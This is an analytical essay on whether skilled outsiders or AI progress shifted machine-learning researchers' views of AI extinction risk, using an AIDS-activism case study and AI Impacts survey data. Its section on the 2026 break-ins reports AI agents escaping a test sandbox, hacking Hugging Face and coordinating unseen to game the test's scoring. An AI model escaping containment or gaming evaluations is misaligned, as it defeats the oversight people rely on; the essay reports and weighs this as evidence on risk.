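The best evidence on shared practice comes from medicine. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, studied American AIDS activists who wanted a say in how researchers tested drugs. Most of their leaders had no scientific training. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts when he joined the protest group ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members.

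Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a stack of papers about a foot high and didn't understand a word. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine was a subculture like surfing, with a lingo that anyone could learn. She still came to meetings with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, and researchers at first assumed she knew nothing. But once she started talking, they often took her concerns seriously, if reluctantly.

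The shared-practice explanation predicts this. Lein's reputation and appearance counted against her, and she had no product for the researchers to admire or use. Epstein found that once activists could talk comfortably about the science, researchers felt bound by their own norms to consider the activists' arguments on their merits. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for mistakes like those in Harrington's first talk, but said Harrington had since become a sophisticated and important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute responsible for the trials, thought some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

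The activists used their knowledge to change the trials. Researchers wanted clean data, so they often excluded patients who had taken other drugs. Terry Sutton was losing his sight to an infection, and he couldn't join a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight because he had already tried a different one. Activists argued that such rules made the data worse, since desperate patients lied to get in or secretly took other medicines. They could cite Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor who had noted in 1983 that some of his colleagues preferred trials that resembled ordinary medical practice. Researchers eventually accepted broader entry rules and let patients take other drugs during trials. Activists also became full voting members of the committees that oversaw the research.

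But the AIDS activists had power as well as knowledge. More than 1,000 people protested at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and again at the National Institutes of Health in 1990. Researchers also needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and activists could influence whether they did. Epstein doesn't claim that learning the scientific language would have been enough. He warns that medicine is more open to outsiders than most sciences, and that AIDS research isn't typical even within medicine.

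People who warn about AI have rarely had such power. Companies can train models without the help of Miles's viewers. Leahy came closest in 2019, when his threat to release a copy of GPT-2 got him a call with OpenAI, but he had that power only until he withdrew the threat.

The activists also had an easier case to make, because they and the researchers both wanted drugs that worked, and the activists were criticising the trials they had learned about. Someone who learns to train neural networks and then asks researchers to stop building larger ones is asking them to give up a goal, for reasons that go well beyond how networks are trained.

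Learning the scientists' language also changed the activists. Some who had demanded looser trials came to favour stricter ones, partly because they wanted hard data about drugs that were disappointing everyone. Other activists accused them of losing touch with patients. People who acquire interactional expertise may get a better hearing partly because they have come to think more like the experts. But this needn't happen. Many of Conjecture's early staff learned the field at EleutherAI without becoming less worried about AI risk.

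### Builders who persuaded nobody

All these people are easy to study because somebody listened to them. Suppose 100 builders and 1,000 essayists had warned about AI, and a tenth of each group were listened to. Competence would have made no difference, but a writer who looked only at the ten successful builders would find ten stories in which competence seemed to explain the builder's success. To measure its effect, we would need to know how many skilled people gave warnings and were ignored, and nobody has counted them.

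Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns automatically and founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In 1960 he warned in *Science* that a machine might carry out the purpose we gave it instead of the one we wanted, and do so too fast for us to stop it. One of his examples was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to play better than Samuel himself. Samuel published a refutation in the same journal within months. So Wiener got a hearing, but he did not persuade Samuel, and AI researchers did little about the problem for decades.

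MIRI's HOL paper is a smaller failure of the same kind, because it won more respect for its difficulty than for its value to safety.

Skilled people can also be wrong. Half of Epstein's later book is about the dispute over what causes AIDS, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*. The best-known dissenter was Peter Duesberg, a distinguished Berkeley virologist who argued that HIV was harmless. Other virologists knew his earlier work but rightly gave it little weight when they examined his claim, and they rejected it. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president, took the claim seriously, and his government delayed giving patients drugs that would have kept many of them alive.

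Choosing only failures would be just as misleading. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses examples from Yudkowsky's past to argue that people should defer to him less. Its author later acknowledged that readers needed to know how he had found the examples. While reading old papers and mailing lists, he had come to think Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. That is a reasonable way to form a suspicion, but someone who then looks for examples will tend to find ones that support it.

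### Should it matter who is speaking?

Yudkowsky thinks people who understand an argument should pay very little attention to who made it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, he imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener should trust the geologist more if both merely assert their claims, but the geologist's fame adds almost nothing if both give equally good technical arguments and the references check out.

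He explains this with a sprinkler. When it is running, the pavement is slippery with 90 percent probability. It runs for a tenth of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability at 9 percent. Someone who already knows the sprinkler is on learns nothing more from hearing that it is night. Likewise, experts tend to believe true things because true things tend to have good arguments. Someone who has fully understood the argument can therefore ignore the expert:

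$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{argument, expert}) = P(\text{true} \mid \text{argument})$$

If that is right, Leahy's models shouldn't affect how anyone judges MIRI's off-switch argument when he repeats it. A machine learning researcher who rejected the argument when Yudkowsky made it but accepted it when Leahy repeated it made a mistake at least once.

Shown competence can get a researcher to read the argument in the first place. There are far more claims about AI than anyone has time to check, and signs of competence help people choose which to consider. The researcher put off by the old job advert probably never got as far as the arguments. Once someone has started reading, competence should matter less.

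Yudkowsky agrees that a speaker's authority should still count for something after a listener has heard the argument. A good authority is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and a listener can't tell what a speaker has left out just by following the argument. Some steps also rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who spent his career on the subject, than to the same statement from himself.

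Arguments about superintelligence contain many steps for which there are few references to look up, so it is reasonable to consider the author's skill, but only for the steps it bears on. A person who has trained many networks probably has better intuitions than a philosopher about whether a wrong goal could survive training unnoticed. But having trained networks doesn't give anyone much of an advantage in judging whether a system with such a goal could overpower governments.

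## Did the outsiders change researchers' minds about risk, or did the models?

A researcher can give an outsider a fair hearing and still think the risk of catastrophe is negligible. Finding out whether researchers' views changed requires asking many of them the same question over several years. Katja Grace has come closest to doing this, by repeating her 2016 survey of AI scientists in 2022, 2023 and 2024 for a project called AI Impacts.

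The dates allow a rough comparison of causes. Gwern's scaling essay, EleutherAI's main models and many of Miles's videos came out between the first two surveys. Between the second and third, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about extinction. MIRI's arguments are the hardest to place in this timeline because other people were passing them on throughout.

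### Four surveys

| Year of survey | Respondents | Outcome they judged | Median probability | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 2042 |

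"High-level machine intelligence" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' page for the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates and the 2024 median come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts collected the answers to the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

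For the older question, people assume that such machines will exist and estimate how likely it is that the long-run effect on humanity will be extremely bad. For the newer one, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, they estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts kept the older question when it added the newer one, and the median answer to the older question was still 5 percent in 2023.

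Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48 percent put it at 10 percent or more. In 2023 the mean answer to the newer question was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave much higher figures.

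The flat median from 2016 to 2022 counts against the idea that the outsiders persuaded the field in those years. It isn't very surprising, because fewer than half of the researchers Gates interviewed in early 2022 had heard of AI alignment, so most of the field probably hadn't heard of the people explaining it either.

One of Grace's checks supports this reading. In 2023 she looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and she writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that their median was also 5 percent. She did this to show that worried people hadn't inflated the result, but it also shows that researchers could arrive at 5 percent without having followed the debate. However, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which uses the 2022 data, found more concern among those who had thought more about the subject,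 so the groups may still differ among people with stronger views, even though their medians match.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that framing questions this way promotes the idea of an existential threat (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He may be right that someone who has never considered extinction will write down 5 percent just because a survey asked. But this should inflate the answers by roughly the same amount each time, so it is more a reason to doubt the reported level of concern than to doubt changes in that level.

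### From 5 percent to 10

The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024, but the mean answer to the same question rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers. If just under half of them say 10 percent or more, and many others say 5, the median is 5. It jumps to 10 as soon as more than half say 10 or more. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents did so when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, so a change in the answers of a few people in every hundred could have doubled the median.

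Those few people needn't have changed their minds. Each survey went to a different set of authors, and the analysis of the 2022 data found that researchers with up to five years' experience were more worried than their seniors. Suppose 40 percent of senior researchers and 60 percent of junior ones always give at least 10 percent. If the junior share of the field grows from 40 to 60 percent, the share of all researchers giving at least 10 percent goes from

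$$0.6 \times 40\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 48\%$$

to

$$0.4 \times 40\% + 0.6 \times 60\% = 52\%.$$

In a hypothetical example, newcomers could raise the median from 5 to 10 without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts would have to survey the same people twice to find out how much of the real change came from newcomers.

The response rate also fell, from 15 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, which would skew the results if worried people were more likely to answer. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and not mentioning risk in the invitation. That seems wise, because people who seek out the subject give very unusual answers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question before the event.

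### ChatGPT, Hinton and Bengio

The models clearly changed what researchers expected AI to be able to do. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 12 years closer, after moving only two years in the previous six. On the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*, Grace called ChatGPT the most salient explanation. She also found it interesting that answers about extinction had changed so little, although both subjects had received plenty of public attention.

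But the main extinction question has no deadline. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will eventually end humanity can learn that AI is coming decades sooner and still answer 5 percent, even though there is less time to do something about it. One version of the question sets a limit of 100 years, but 2059 and 2047 both fall well within that. So researchers could easily have come to see the risk as much more urgent without changing their answers.

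Much of the change in Hinton's and Bengio's views was about urgency. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had also come to suspect that digital networks learn better than brains, because many copies of a network can share what each has learned. Bengio similarly said in a TED talk, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that researchers had expected AI to take "decades or centuries", but it might take only a few years.

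Neither Hinton nor Bengio mentions Leahy, Gwern or Miles when explaining his change of mind about risk. They could still owe something to the outsiders, since a short timeline is frightening only to someone who has a reason to think that very capable systems would act against people. MIRI had been giving such reasons long before ChatGPT, but so had Stuart Russell, and Norbert Wiener had made a version of the argument in 1960. We therefore can't tell where Hinton or Bengio got the argument just because he makes it.

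Like Leahy and the heads of the leading AI companies, both men signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made it much less embarrassing for ML researchers to discuss the subject. But it gave no probability, and someone who thought the chance was 2 percent could honestly sign it, so the signatures are weak evidence that anyone's estimate had risen.

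Grace ran her third survey that October, when ChatGPT had been out for almost a year and the statement for five months. The median estimate was still 5 percent, so neither the models nor respondents' famous colleagues had raised it much yet. If opinions take a couple of years to shift, the rise in the fourth survey could be a delayed effect. But by then the influence of the models can't be separated from that of the colleagues, because Hinton and Bengio were themselves reacting to the models.

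The models may also have worked in a way that an estimate of extinction doesn't capture. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, recalls that colleagues used to avoid speculating about the future because the field had earned a bad reputation by overpromising. Now AI can do so much that little speculation is needed. This would make all the outsiders easier to listen to, including Yudkowsky, without anyone having to become a better messenger. It is a serious rival to the view that Leahy got a better reception because he could build things. (The same researcher adds that some colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, and otherwise seem to live as they did before.)

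### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could outwit it. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know this was happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

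The break-in comes closer to the outsiders' warnings than anything ChatGPT did in 2022. Unlike Miles's imaginary tea robot, these systems actually broke into a company, largely for a score. An ML researcher could still reasonably describe the break-in as a security failure at a company that was deliberately testing hacking ability. Nobody died, and the agents hadn't tried to take over anything beyond what they needed for the test.

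The loudest reactions came from people who had long been worried. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)). Hubinger had led the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers that Miles explained, so he was familiar with the idea years before the events of that summer.

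Much the same is true of the video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published that month with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The videos show that some people inside the companies are worried and willing to say so, but not how many.

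There are a few signs that views have changed. Eli Pariser attended The Curve, a conference in Berkeley for AI researchers, executives and activists, that autumn. His *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (2026) reports that one leader of an AI lab, anonymous under the conference's rules, said there that the Hugging Face incident had substantially increased his concern about losing control. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some industry observers who used to be more sceptical have partly changed their view.

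Mother Jones considers a METR report of 5 November the most influential new evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying competitors could have used it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on much of this, as they once had to trust MIRI, although METR's researchers at least had access to the company's data.

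The only poll of ordinary AI researchers since the break-ins doesn't suggest a sudden change of mind. Cybernews questioned 103 of them in the first nine days of October, and just over four in ten put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or more (Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*). This is lower than the 51 percent that AI Impacts found in 2024, but the questions differ, and a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. Concern could have risen or fallen since 2024 without showing up in this poll.

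Headlines about a "10 percent" risk add to the confusion because they use the figure for different events. The AI Impacts median covers extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time. Hinton called 10 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave the same figure for more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if safeguards don't improve. Listing these estimates by date gives a false impression of consensus.

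### Why some researchers remain unconvinced

Yann LeCun saw the same models as Hinton and Bengio and drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks that systems trained mainly on text lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make advanced AI safe as they develop it, much as they did with jet engines. The first argument is about how soon the danger could arrive, so better language models weaken it somewhat, but they do much less to weaken the other two. The Hugging Face agents showed that a system can do harm without wanting power for its own sake, but LeCun could answer that engineers learn from this kind of failure. The outsiders reply that engineers can't learn from a failure that kills everyone.

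Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction are too vague to test. This is a fair criticism of many forecasts. Some steps in the argument can be tested, and Langosco and colleagues tested one by moving the coin in CoinRun, but no experiment can safely test the last step.

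Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, questions the step from software to a deadly virus. He compares making one to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* contrasts this with the view of Thomas Larsen, formerly of MIRI, who thinks a superintelligent system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Xing knows far more than most people in this debate about how hard that work is. His objection is strongest against systems roughly as capable as today's, but Larsen assumes a much more capable one. Leahy's experience training networks and Gwern's experience reading about them wouldn't help much to settle this disagreement.

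The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts and found them divided. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg saw a 60 to 80 percent chance that, by 2050, AI will end humanity or permanently take away its control over the future. Others thought the evidence was very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

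Many researchers who accept that there is some risk of extinction are more worried about other things. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 percent considered AI that spreads false information a matter of substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, reported by Portfolio, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

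Accepting the risk does not lead researchers to share Leahy's politics. When AI Impacts asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current speed. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5 to 9 percent, but ControlAI's position remains far from the mainstream. More research on AI safety had much wider support, at 72 percent. An ML researcher can support that without being persuaded of much, and it may also fund their colleagues' work.

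### Who entered the field

If the outsiders had a large effect, it was probably more on who works on AI safety than on what established researchers believe. That effect would barely show up in surveys of ML authors. If Miles, Gwern and EleutherAI had together brought 200 people into the field, that would be a lot for AI safety, but only about 1 percent of the roughly 20,000 authors AI Impacts contacts. Many of the 200 might not even publish at the conferences the surveys cover.

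Some people who came in early now have influence that doesn't depend on popularity with their colleagues. Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra had both done poorly with Gates and Burns's participants, but by November 2026 Christiano sat on OpenAI's board and Cotra worked at METR. Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, previously worked at MIRI. MIRI never won over the ML field, but people who had taken its arguments seriously were available when companies started to need them.

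Here, unlike in the surveys, the dates also suggest that the outsiders changed minds. ChatGPT can't have drawn in anyone who was working on alignment before November 2022, or anyone who took up the subject after watching Miles in 2017. Yudkowsky had persuaded Miles even earlier, when no AI system could write a convincing paragraph.

Shivanshu Purohit's case is less clear-cut, because he came to EleutherAI because of GPT-3, and the people there got him interested in alignment. Both the model and the outsiders seem to have been necessary, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit. Separating their influence is even harder after ChatGPT, since many people who started watching Miles's videos in 2023 were presumably looking for an explanation of something they had just seen a computer do.
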